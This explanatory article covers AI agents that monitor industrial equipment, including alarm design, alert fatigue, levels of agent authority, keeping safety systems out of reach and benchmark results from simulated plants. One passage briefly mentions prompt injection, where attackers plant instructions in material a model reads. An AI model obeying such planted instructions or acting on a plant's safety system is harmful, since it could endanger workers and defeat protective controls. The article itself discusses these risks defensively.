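# Background AI agents that monitor industrial equipment: designing alerts, avoiding alert fatigue and keeping human oversight

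## What a background monitoring agent is and where it sits in a plant

A background monitoring agent is an AI system that runs continuously in a factory, power station or chemical plant, reads data from the equipment and contacts a worker when something seems wrong. Events in the data or a timer start it, so nobody has to ask it a question. The agents that industrial suppliers offered in 2026 use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look up records and write an explanation. Plants that install them already have sensors, automatic alarms and protective equipment, and their workers often receive more alarms than they can use.

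Suppose that at two in the morning a flake of metal breaks off the outer ring of a bearing in a cooling-water pump. Each ball that rolls over the pit knocks lightly against the housing. At a steady shaft speed the knocks come at a regular frequency, and a vibration sensor on the housing records them. Flow and pressure stay normal and the bearing is barely warmer than the day before, so no reading crosses a limit in the control system and the control room sees no change. A separate condition monitoring system, which looks for the frequencies typical of bearing damage, detects a rise above its threshold and adds an entry to a list that an analyst will open at eight.

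The new entry starts the agent. It retrieves the pump's maintenance records and finds that a technician replaced the same bearing fourteen months earlier after poor lubrication. It compares the vibration with that earlier case, looks up the lubrication procedure in the manual and drafts a work order. It attaches the draft to a short message that reports probable wear of the outer ring and recommends checking the grease and taking a hand-held reading on the day shift. The message goes out at two in the morning only if the damage looks severe enough for the bearing to fail within hours. If the bearing seems to have weeks left, the message waits until the start of the shift, when a technician reads it, goes to the pump and either confirms the work order or records that the sensor had come loose.

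### The layers of a plant

Sensors are the bottom layer, and there are a great many of them. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) uses one 300-megawatt unit of a Chinese power station as its running example. The unit's control system read 24,079 variables every 0.2 seconds, and engineers had configured alarms on 1,942 of them, about 8%. The rest triggered no automatic signal to a person, and much of the case for a background agent is that it can monitor them.

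The control system keeps flows, temperatures and pressures where operators want them and generates the plant's ordinary alarms, most of which compare one reading with one fixed limit. In *OperAItor* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that run a chemical process, a high alarm with limit *L* and margin *h* comes on when the reading *x* ≥ *L* and clears only when *x* < *L* − *h*. With a limit of 90 °C and a margin of 3 °C, a bearing-temperature alarm would come on at 90 °C and stay on until the reading fell below 87 °C. The margin stops a reading that hovers near the limit from repeatedly switching the alarm on and off.

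The benchmark's designers deliberately set the alarm limits below the protective limits, so that a worsening fault first raises an alarm, then activates an interlock (automatic logic that forces or blocks an action) and finally stops the plant. Acknowledging the alarm changes neither the process nor the interlock. In plants with serious hazards, a safety instrumented system provides this protection. It is independent equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. It can also generate alarms, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, covers them along with those of the control system. A background agent belongs outside this protective layer, because the protection has to work when the agent is wrong, slow or switched off.

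Condition monitoring runs alongside the control system and tracks the health of machines more than the state of the process. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in process plants. Sensors send recordings to a database, on a schedule or when something looks anomalous. Software extracts features such as the frequencies at which balls pass over the inner and outer rings of a bearing, and applies thresholds that analysts have chosen for each component. An analyst then examines whatever crosses a threshold. These systems rarely miss a fault, but they raise many needless alarms, and according to the paper, fewer than 20% of alarms are considered informative. The analysts consulted for the paper wanted fewer false alarms, particularly from bad cables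 and sensors, but thought that better estimates of a fault's severity would help them most. People still make most of the judgements about how severe a fault is, how long the part will last and when to repair it.

The analyst's conclusion goes into the maintenance work-order system, the database where staff request jobs, assign them and record what they found. An agent uses it to file proposed jobs and to look up what went wrong before. Old work orders are also the closest thing most plants have to a labelled record of faults, which is why Löwenmark and colleagues built their agent around them.

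### Who receives the message, and how long they have

Control-room operators have the least time. They monitor the process, handle alarms, diagnose problems and carry out control actions. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), automation has put them in an awkward position, because they have little to do while the automatic system copes but become critical the moment an alarm sounds. They then often have only minutes before it is too late to act. If the pump's bearing seized, an operator would have to start the standby pump before the loss of cooling tripped the process.

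A maintenance technician usually works on the scale of a shift. The reliability engineer or condition monitoring analyst, who decides whether a machine can run until the next planned stop, has days or weeks. Löwenmark and colleagues collected questions from such specialists, including which bearing faults have worsened most since last week and whether there are signs of faults in areas with maintenance planned within a month. The engineer or analyst is the right person to alert in the early hours of the pump's decline, because an operator could do little with the same message.

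Some sites already encode these differences in rules. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes how the cooling plant of a neutrino detector at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, divides its alarms into critical and non-critical. A critical alarm sends the coordinator a text at any hour and also reaches the laboratory's dispatch centre, where staff have a prioritized list of experts to call. A non-critical alarm at night waits until business hours. No AI is involved, but an agent that chooses recipients case by case should do at least as well.

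### What the language model adds

The idea of an agent that works without a request comes from office software. Chase (2025), who heads LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, gave the description that much of the field now uses. *Introducing ambient agents* defines ambient agents as ones that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", possibly on several events at once. They do not need a message from a person to start, and many run on a schedule. Chase did not expect them to be fully autonomous, and distinguished cases in which an agent notifies a person, asks a question or submits an action for review. The worked example was an email assistant. Delay matters less for email than for plant equipment, because an unanswered message mostly stays as it was, while a damaged bearing keeps wearing as the agent waits for a reply.

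A threshold alarm on the pump would give a tag number, a reading and a time. The language model can add what a technician would otherwise have to look up. The chip company NVIDIA describes an agent that does this in *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management with NVIDIA Nemotron*. For each alarm, the agent gathers recent sensor data, the site's written procedure and similar past cases. It then calls specialist programs, such as a frequency analysis to determine whether a bearing is failing or the sensor is faulty. It produces a short report with an observation, a suspected cause, a remedy and a recommended action. Conventional software does the numerical work, while the model chooses which tools to use and combines their results.

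The model can link an unusual reading to a suspected cause using the failure modes and effects analysis, a table in which engineers list how each part can fail and which sensor readings would change. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) treats linking readings to causes as the assistant's central task, and warns that a wrong answer may mislead the people who maintain or operate the machine. Unlike an alarm that gives no cause, an alert that names the wrong one can send a technician to the wrong part. NVIDIA concedes that its agent will occasionally choose the wrong tools or give the right ones bad inputs.

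The proposed next step can go beyond a single inspection. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) envisages maintenance agents that generate schedules, coordinate spare parts and dispatch work orders. These tasks all depend on an estimate of how long the part will last, which the models are less able to provide. Löwenmark and colleagues say that their own agents lack a robust picture of how a fault will develop and infer the urgency of a repair from similar past cases. For the pump, an agent might report that the last similar bearing ran for another five weeks. That is useful, but it comes from a single bearing, which may have carried a different load.

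### Products on offer in 2026

Emerson makes the Ovation control system for power stations and waterworks, and its agent is designed for the control room. *Meet the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, a 2026 product sheet, describes software that follows the control system's alarm stream in real time and leaves the existing alarm display unchanged. The agent supplements each alarm with related alarms, process context and initial guidance on what to check, and condenses a burst of alarms into a summary of the likely cause. Emerson also promises that it "eliminates nuisance alarms", but the sheet contains no alarm counts, response times or error rates to support this. In *Ovation AI Agents*, an overview of the product family, Emerson says that operators stay "firmly in control" and that some of the agents are still going through the release cycle.

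Augury, which sells vibration and temperature sensors for machines, has added what it calls role-based agents, which sit closer to the equipment. *AI Agents Bring Unified Context to Manufacturing Operations* (Leonida) describes a Maintenance Agent that tracks the condition of machines, raises alerts and schedules maintenance autonomously, and a Reliability Agent that independently carries out approved decisions. The article also refers to "human-approved decisions", and a buyer would want to know which decisions those are and whether they include maintenance schedules. The article is trade-press coverage of an announcement and reports no test results.

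NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, announced at the COMPUTEX trade show, is a design for others to build on (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). A technical post of 4 November gives more detail and offers early access (NVIDIA, 2026). A "factory manager" agent connects to a plant's existing data and directs specialist agents, and developers define which decisions an operator must review. In the worked example, an optical inspection machine on a circuit-board line flags a board. One agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to take it to rework, and a third investigates the cause and writes a report. This is quality control on a production line, which is a different problem from detecting slow wear inside a machine.

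The figures published with the blueprint include both projections and reported results. Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, projects an 80% improvement in the time needed to find root causes, 15% higher labour productivity and 10% fewer machine failures. NVIDIA also reports achieved results, including those of a system that Spingence is developing for Cooler Master, which caught 99.6% of defects, cut the number that escaped inspection by 78% and tripled inspection capacity. These results are for visual inspection, and they give little idea of the burden of false alerts on inspectors because they don't include the number of good parts that the system flagged.

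Published research on agents for machine health is small but more open about its limits. Löwenmark and colleagues evaluated their prototype on industrial data with help from an experienced analyst, and they call the results preliminary. They found that the prototype gave meaningful support for managing alarms. This is some evidence that specialists can use such a tool, but it does not establish how many faulty bearings the agent would miss over a year or how many needless trips it would cause.

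### Alarms, alerts and alert fatigue

Plant engineers use the word "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains the definition in the two main standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. An alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The definition excludes messages to maintenance technicians, however serious, and messages that are for information only, so the agent's note about the pump is not an alarm.

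ISA-18.2 uses "alert" for an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes the standard, later extended the category beyond the control room in *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), which covers messages to other roles. When designing an agent, it is more practical to count any message the agent uses to seek a worker's attention as an alert, whether or not it is also an alarm, because all these messages draw on the same limited attention. The narrower distinction still determines where a message should appear, because, according to exida, one reason alarm lists become unmanageable is that plants use them to communicate everything an operator might need to know.

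A false alert reports a fault that is absent, as when a loose cable produces a signal that resembles bearing damage. A nuisance alarm requires no action, though the reading behind it may be correct. If operators shut a pump down for cleaning and a low-flow alarm sounds, the flow is low but nobody needs to do anything. Better sensors and detection reduce false alerts, but they wouldn't stop this low-flow alarm. An engineer can stop it only by making it depend on whether the pump should be running. Some alarms are both false and a nuisance. On the power-station unit that Wang and colleagues studied, an alarm on the temperature spread across 54 sensors came on 105 times in one hour because of measurement noise, never for longer than two seconds.

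Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows too many alerts, or too many useless ones. Wang and colleagues describe two reasons operators fail to respond to alarms. Useless alarms produce a "cry wolf" effect, which leads operators to ignore correct ones too. Alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, even when every one is correct. The power-station unit averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes in March 2014, compared with an industry guideline equivalent to one.

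The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example of alarm overload. Wang and colleagues report that two operators received 275 different alarms in the 10.7 minutes before it, or one every 2.3 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated the accident. According to its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a lightning storm had upset the plant that morning. About five hours later, liquid hydrocarbons were still flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

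The regulator lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures, along with poor maintenance, an unassessed plant modification, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. It also criticizes control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process. A tool that condensed the 275 alarms might have helped the two operators. But the control system showed the stuck valve as open, and an agent that read the same signal would have had the same wrong information unless it also compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it.

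## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

In the pump example, the agent drafted a work order and left the decision to a technician. Its designer could instead have limited it to answering questions about the pump, or let it switch to the standby pump itself. The same wrong diagnosis would waste a few minutes of an analyst's time if the agent only answered questions, but could stop the plant if it switched pumps itself.

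### From answering questions to operating the pump

Löwenmark and colleagues describe four levels of assistance for condition monitoring. At the first level, the agent uses maintenance records to answer questions and helps to manage alarms and reports. At the second, it makes a diagnosis when an analyst asks for one. At the third, it runs alongside the analysts and either raises alarms itself or verifies those of the existing system. At the fourth, it writes maintenance reports for common, easily identified faults. None of these levels involves the process controls, so a designer considering the full range has to add two more, one where the agent proposes control actions and one where it carries them out.

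| Authority | What the agent does about the pump | Cost of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Finds earlier work on the bearing | A misleading answer | Yes, if they check the record before acting | Only when someone asks |
| Diagnose on request | Compares the vibration with past cases and names a likely fault | An inspection of the wrong part, or false reassurance | Usually, unless the bearing is close to failure | A few minutes per request |
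| Raise or verify alerts | Messages a technician, or marks an existing alarm as redundant | A needless trip to the pump, or a damaged bearing that nobody inspects | They can't recover the time lost on a missed fault | Some for every alert |
| Draft work orders | Prepares a job to check the grease or replace the bearing | Wasted labour and a good bearing thrown away | Easily, until work starts | One review per draft |
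| Propose a control action | Recommends a switch to the standby pump | An operator approves a harmful switch or loses time rejecting it | Yes before approval; afterwards it depends on the process | An operator's immediate attention |
| Carry out a control action | Starts the standby pump and stops the damaged one | Loss of cooling if the standby pump doesn't work | They can switch back, but can't undo a plant stop | None beforehand, a review afterwards |

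Answering questions is the most mature use, because it requires no analysis of sensor signals, but its errors can be hard to notice. Löwenmark and colleagues built a prototype that a user asked to check whether part of a paper mill needed lubrication. It searched old notes for lubrication problems that still needed follow-up. The user might just as easily have wanted an estimate based on the current vibration, which the notes could not provide. An analyst who asked the same question about the cooling-water pump could conclude from old notes that the bearing was fine.

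For diagnosis, the prototype's assessments matched the analysts' notes in 71% of cases, including partly correct answers, as graded by another language model. Simple keyword rules applied to the same kind of retrieved records matched in 36%. The prototype is accurate enough to help an analyst who will look at the vibration anyway, but not to issue a work order that nobody reads before a technician takes the pump apart.

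The prototype also raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy machines. Each test covered less than three weeks of data, and the paper acknowledges that longer runs would produce more false alarms. It calls for further testing before an agent verifies alarms in the field. If the agent verifies alarms only by ranking them, an analyst can still find the pump alarm at the bottom of the list, but if it discards alarms that it judges redundant, a mistake can hide the fault altogether.

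Löwenmark and colleagues suggest cable and sensor faults as candidates for automatic maintenance reports, once analysts have verified such reports in field trials. These faults are common, and they were the main source of the prototype's false alarms. They are also cheap to check, even when the cable turns out to be sound. But wrongly reporting a cable fault is expensive if the odd signal came from a damaged bearing and the technician closes the job after checking the cable.

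Work orders are a sensible place to start. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises plants to begin with drafts and automate more only after validating the controls. The article also distinguishes between whether a repair is technically suitable and whether it is feasible. A new bearing may be the right repair for a pump even though the store has no spare or the standby pump is out of service. Limits on cost or type of job can let the agent approve some work while people review the rest. Gribbins (2026), in *The Fleet Shop Gets an AI Assistant*, describes a commercial tool for vehicle fleets that drafts work orders and approves routine work within limits set by the fleet. A plant could likewise let its agent order a grease check but require a signature for a bearing replacement.

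### Notify, question and review

The designer also has to choose among Chase's three ways of involving a person: notify, question and review.

Notifying means flagging something important without acting on it. For example, Chase's email assistant points out a document that only its user can sign. For the pump, the notification is the message to the technician about probable bearing wear.

The agent asks a question when it needs information before it can continue. The email assistant might ask whether its user wants to attend a conference. The pump agent might ask whether anyone has greased the bearing since yesterday, or whether the standby pump is available. Such questions take seconds to answer and can provide information that no sensor measures.

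In a review, the agent prepares an action and a person approves it, edits it or sends it back with instructions. Chase recommends building a compulsory review into dangerous actions, such as emailing an important client. For the pump, the equivalent actions are issuing a work order and switching to the standby.

Chase argues that review lowers the stakes because the agent cannot take the action by itself. But the bearing keeps wearing while a request waits, so the designer has to specify what happens if nobody replies. For example, the agent might contact the shift supervisor after ten minutes. Requiring review of every minor action can also fail, because people who approve routine requests all day may stop reading them.

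### Keeping the safety system out of reach

The agent should never be able to alter or bypass the safety instrumented system. Suppose it attributes a high-pressure reading to a faulty sensor, but the pressure really is high. The safety system will still stop the process, unless the agent can bypass it and does so because of the same wrong diagnosis.

The simulated plant in *OperAItor* enforces this separation by the order in which it applies commands. The ordinary controllers issue a command, the agent can modify it within set limits, and the protective logic can then override both. The agent cannot change the limits at which the protection acts. The protective logic also uses the true state of the simulated process, so it is unaffected by biased sensor readings that reach the controllers and the agent. Real protective equipment has no access to the true state, so it needs its own sensors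 to get similar independence.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants because they can invent plausible but false information. It also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that a model reads. Telling the agent to leave the safety system alone is therefore weak protection. It is better to give the agent no connection through which it could send that system a command.

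According to the guidance, language models typically run on a company's business network and may use data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment. An agent on the business network can answer questions, diagnose faults, send alerts and draft work orders. Letting it start a pump requires a new connection back into the control system, which creates security risks that the first four levels of authority avoid.

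### Automatic checks in place of approval

If waiting for human approval is too slow, software could check each proposed action instead. *OperAItor*, published by two researchers at Imperial College London in November 2026, compares several ways of doing this.

Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standbys and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The process is hypothetical, because the real reaction normally takes place in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

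The researchers built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, a leaking drum, a biased pressure sensor and a loss of cooling to the condenser that turns the column's vapour back into liquid. Ten scenarios contain one fault, seven contain two and three contain three. Statistical monitoring looks for departures from normal operation, and a diagnosis step ranks the possible faults. With context from a database of the plant's equipment and permitted actions, the language model then proposes up to three commands. It can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.

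Software first rejects any command that is malformed or out of range. The researchers then compared five arrangements:

- No further check: the first valid command goes ahead.
- A language-model judge: a second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
- A digital twin: a copy of the simulation runs the proposal for 30 minutes of plant time and compares the result with doing nothing.
- Fixed rules: software checks that the proposal cites real evidence, identifies the hazard, and complies with the agent's authority and the plant's procedures.
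- Fixed rules plus projection: the same rules, followed by a 30-minute simulation.

After a rejection, the model can try again, up to a total of four proposals. If all four fail, the plant receives no new command unless the digital twin selects a partial remedy that improves on doing nothing.

The projection in the last arrangement measures how close the plant comes to a protective limit. For a reading *s* with normal value *s*₀ and upper limit *L*, the margin is *m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀), which equals 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The software finds the lowest margin of any monitored variable over the 30 minutes. It rejects an action that would cross a limit or make the lowest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be if the agent did nothing. Column pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35 bar. Suppose column pressure is the variable closest to its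 limit and would peak at 1.14 bar if the agent did nothing, a margin of 0.6. An action that let it peak at 1.245 bar would reduce the margin to 0.3, so the software would reject it even though the pressure stayed below the limit.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops when the agent could make one decision per fault and could make another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

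| Model | No further check | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Fixed rules plus projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The first three models each had only 7 stops without a check and between 5 and 8 with one, so most of the improvement came from letting the agent respond at all, using a short list of permitted commands. The researchers ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops is weak evidence for any particular check.

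Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, is the exception, with 13 stops unchecked and 7 under the fixed rules. The rules seem to have done more than block bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model issued no command, but with the rules it started a standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules require the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence and the relevant procedure, which may have steered it towards a usable command. The study does not separate that effect from the effect of the checking.

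The language-model judge raised the smallest model's count to 15. Because the judge was the same model that made the proposal, it could easily repeat the error behind a bad one, and it could not calculate the action's effect on the plant. This kind of judge is a poor replacement for human approval.

Checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes. The plant then stopped 9 times without a check, 11 times with the judge, 6 times with rules plus projection, and 5 times with either the digital twin or the fixed rules. The diagnosis method and the feedback after rejections also differed in these runs, so the frequency of decisions may not fully explain the difference. In one run, the unchecked agent made a fault worse. The drum that holds the column's condensed liquid was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drew out more liquid.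 The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. With the digital twin, the agent reduced the feed and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

Most configurations failed in seven scenarios, three with the leaking drum and four with the loss of condenser cooling. In a separate test of the four cooling scenarios, the researchers tried each action in a catalogue of permitted actions on its own. None kept the plant within its limits, though a combination might have. An agent that finds no acceptable action should call an operator immediately, because a better check cannot help when every option on the list fails.

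The researchers also estimate that the checked configurations of the three stronger models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. About 90% of that loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per plant stop, so the dollar figures provide little information beyond the number of stops.

An automatic check can replace a person only on the points it tests. Fixed rules can establish that the agent has the authority and evidence to start a standby pump, but they do not predict whether the flow will recover. A simulation can predict the flow, but it does not detect that a technician has taken the pump apart. An operator who is asked to approve the start may know this or can find out.

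### What a perfectly matched model leaves out

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state and the fault in progress. In a real plant, engineers would have to set up the twin from sensor readings and a diagnosis, either of which may be wrong. When the monitoring first confirmed a fault, the benchmark's rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin set up from the top-ranked diagnosis would have simulated the wrong fault, and the wrong action might have passed the check. At Milford Haven, a twin that used the false valve signal would have predicted that liquid was leaving the vessel.

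The simulation also paused while the agent worked. With fixed rules plus projection, Qwen3 8B took an average of 398 seconds per decision on the researchers' equipment. If one of the column's pumps fails, the plant stops after about 414 seconds, so a decision that slow would leave almost no time to detect the failure and start the standby pump. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds, so the delay depends heavily on the model and the check.

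The comparison is also limited because nobody was responding to the alarms in the 18 scenarios that ended in a stop. An operator could have started a standby pump, and so could the simple control logic that many plants already use. The fall from 18 stops to between 5 and 8 shows the value of responding to a fault, but the study did not test whether an agent with an automatic check does better than one that asks an operator for approval.

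### The case for more autonomy, and the case against

One argument for autonomy is that every approval request interrupts someone, often for an action they could easily reverse. Another is speed. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) point out in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* that operators have little experience of rare faults and must handle them under time pressure, often during an alarm flood. They also cite a forecast that more than 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030.

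Some simulation results support the argument from speed. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on a simulated mixing plant and checked each action with a simulation and fixed rules. Both models recovered from a complete pump failure in all ten runs, in under 40 seconds on average. A degraded pump, which is closer to the worn-bearing case, was harder. GPT-4.1-mini again succeeded every time, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only five of ten because it kept switching on the degraded pump along with the correct equipment.

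Letting an agent act without approval is most useful when a fault needs a response within minutes, has several possible causes and calls for an action that staff can reverse. If a fault has one well-known remedy, conventional logic can apply it without a language model. Waiting an hour for approval does no harm when a bearing has weeks left.

The main objection to autonomy concerns unfamiliar faults. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can validate actions only against faults someone has already modelled. Supporters of autonomy can reply that people also struggle with unfamiliar faults, and that a well-designed agent hands over control when it has no valid options left. In the framework Vyas and Mercangöz propose, control then passes to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator.

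This reply is only partly convincing. An operator can take over when the system detects that the agent has failed, but a wrong diagnosis that passes every check won't trigger a handover. The operator also takes over after the agent has used up some of the available time, and may be out of practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that relying heavily on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, and recommend training staff to verify its output with other instruments and their own senses.

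The other objection is that responsibility becomes unclear. If the agent stops the wrong pump, the blame might fall on the model's developer, the company that installed it, the engineer who wrote the rules or the operator on shift. A supporter of automatic action could answer that automatic checks leave a better record than a hurried approval over the phone. The fixed rules in *OperAItor*, for example, draw on an auditable log of measurements and alarms. Such a log helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but the plant still has to decide in advance who is responsible for the agent's actions. The joint guidance tells owners to agree on roles and responsibilities with suppliers and installers.

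A plant can treat each automatic permission as a standing approval from a named engineer, who sets its conditions and can withdraw it. The engineer might let the agent start the standby cooling-water pump at any hour, unless someone has isolated it for maintenance. The agent would still need an operator's approval to stop the damaged pump, because running an extra pump usually does little harm, while stopping the only working one cuts off the cooling.

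## Choosing what runs all the time and when the language model is called

In the pump example, the language model ran only after the condition monitoring system added an entry to its list. The designer could instead have run the model on every machine every half hour, or used a new detector to trigger it. This choice affects the running cost, how soon the agent detects a fault and which faults it can't detect at all.

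| | Polling on a timer | Detector that calls the model | Standard alarm that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs continuously | A clock | A rule or small model that scores every reading | The plant's existing alarms |
| What the language model receives | A summary of recent readings from every machine | Readings and records for one suspicious machine | The alarm, related readings, procedures and past cases |
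| What it produces | A verdict of healthy or faulty, often with a likely cause | A decision to alert or dismiss, with a likely cause | An explanation of an alarm that has already sounded |
| Cost | At least one call per machine per poll, even if nothing is wrong | One call per suspicion | One call per alarm |
| Detection delay | Up to a full interval, or longer if the first poll misses the fault | The time the score takes to cross its threshold, plus seconds for the model | The delay of the alarm itself |
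| Typical failure | False alerts caused by normal noise | The detector misses a fault, so the model never sees it | A plausible explanation that names the wrong cause |

### Polling on a timer

A poll is one scheduled check of a machine. Software summarizes the last few hours of readings, the language model decides whether a fault is developing, and the agent alerts someone if so. Nobody has to build a detector first, and the model can respond to combinations of readings that no engineer wrote a rule for.

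With polling, the number of model calls depends on the number of machines and the polling interval, however few faults there are. A plant that checks 500 machines every 30 minutes, with one call per check, makes 24,000 calls a day. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of software that screens computer security events, a call cost about $0.0008 with a light model and $0.009 with Gemini 4. At those prices, the plant would spend about $19 a day with the light model or $216 with Gemini 4. Longer prompts or more calls per check would raise the cost in proportion.

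The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the first correct alert. If a fault starts at a random moment, shows in the data at once and is certain to be recognized at the next poll, the average delay is *T*/2, where *T* is the interval between polls. If each poll instead has an independent probability *p* of recognizing the fault, the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), which is 45 minutes for a 30-minute interval and *p* = 0.5. Real polls aren't independent, because successive ones share most of their data, so if one poll misses a faint fault, the next may well miss it too.

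Such delays hardly matter for a bearing with weeks of life left, but they make polling unsuitable for sudden failures. In *OperAItor*, the simulated plant stopped about 414 seconds after one of the column's pumps failed. With polling every 30 minutes, the chance of a poll in that time would be less than one in four.

Letting the model choose its own interval can be expensive. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks in simulated web applications such as email and share trading. One version of the agent chose how long to pause between checks. The other had a tool that compared the text of the page once a second and called the model only when something new appeared. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 had a median cost of $4.65 per task and completed 56% of tasks with the pauses, compared with $0.48 and 69% with the tool. The pausing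 agents often waited only five to ten seconds between checks, and most of GPT-5.4's failures on the long tasks came from giving up before the event happened. GPT-5.4 did react faster with the pauses, in a median of 38.9 seconds compared with 54.8 with the tool. A plant can avoid the excessive checking by setting the interval in ordinary software.

Polling did better in one part of the benchmark, the ten-minute tasks that required the agent to do something, such as opening messages to look for an attachment. GPT-5.4 succeeded 60% of the time with polling and 50% with the tool. One likely reason is that the tool only detects changes on the open page. Similarly, a vibration detector can miss early damage if the first sign is metal in the oil.

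### The Onnes refrigerator study

*Onnes* (Narisetty, Kattamanchi and Kore, July 2026) tested polling on a simulated dilution refrigerator, a machine that cools quantum processors to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. The simulator combines the physics of cooling with noise patterns from a real refrigerator's logs and can introduce five faults. Three of them (a helium leak, a blockage and heat entering through the wiring) raise the same temperatures and are easier to tell apart by flow and pressure.

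The agent has five roles, each a separate call to a language model. The Sentinel judges whether a fault is developing, the Diagnostician names it, the Operator proposes a remedy, the Guardian can veto the remedy and the Supervisor gives the final verdict. Only the Sentinel ran in the continuous test, which simulated 24 hours of operation. Every 30 simulated minutes, it read a summary of the previous four hours and reported whether something was wrong, with low, medium or high confidence. A helium leak began about halfway through the test.

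With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the Sentinel raised 11 false alerts in 41 polls and detected the leak after 29.5 minutes. Afterwards, the researchers applied confidence gating to the same 41 polls, ignoring any alert below a chosen level of confidence.

| Confidence required | False alerts | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 11 | 29.5 minutes |
| Medium or high | 6 | 29.5 minutes |
| High | 1 | 59.5 minutes |

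Requiring medium confidence removed almost half the false alerts without any delay. Requiring high confidence removed all but one, but the first alert about the leak no longer counted, so the plant would have waited for the next poll. The researchers tried the gates on a single run, and a different setting might work better on another.

The figure of 11 in 41 also understates how often the Sentinel was wrong on healthy data. Only polls before the leak could produce false alerts, and the timings imply that there were 17 of those, so the Sentinel reported a fault in about two-thirds of the healthy polls. With the high-confidence gate, it did so in one of the 17. At that rate, 500 machines with a combined 24,000 polls a day would produce about 1,400 false alerts daily. One run is too little to establish a rate, but at this volume even rare errors produce many alerts.

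The 29.5-minute delay comes from the polling schedule. The last poll before the leak was half a minute before it began, so the next chance to detect it came 29.5 minutes after it started. No model could have detected the leak sooner in this run, however early it became visible in the readings. Measuring a shorter delay would require more frequent polls or a leak that began later in the interval.

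The researchers also ran the Sentinel nine times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three kinds of fault and three random noise patterns for each. It detected eight of the faults after 29.5 minutes and the ninth, a helium leak, after 59.5, and raised no false alerts. The researchers ran Opus only once, so these results don't establish that Gemini is the better monitor. The logs show that Opus mistook ordinary fluctuations in the noisiest channels for faults, and the noise in that run may have been unusually misleading.

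A model with a count of zero could still raise many false alerts in daily use. If the faults began at the same time as in the Opus run, as the identical delays suggest, the nine runs contained about 150 healthy polls. A model with a false-alert rate of 2% per poll would make no errors in 150 independent polls about one time in twenty, but at 24,000 polls a day it would raise 480 false alerts daily. The gap between the two models is still large enough that a plant should retest the agent whenever it changes models.

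### One call or five

In a separate test on 200 short scenarios, all five roles worked together to detect and name faults. They detected faults almost as well as a random forest, a conventional classifier that the researchers had trained on 300 labelled simulations. They were much worse at naming the fault, getting 68.5% correct compared with the random forest's 98.5%. They named none of the 29 helium leaks correctly and called 23 of them blockages. Giving the Diagnostician six labelled examples and taking a majority vote of three diagnoses raised the five roles' accuracy to 99%. The researchers call that figure optimistic because they chose the settings knowing where the roles had failed.

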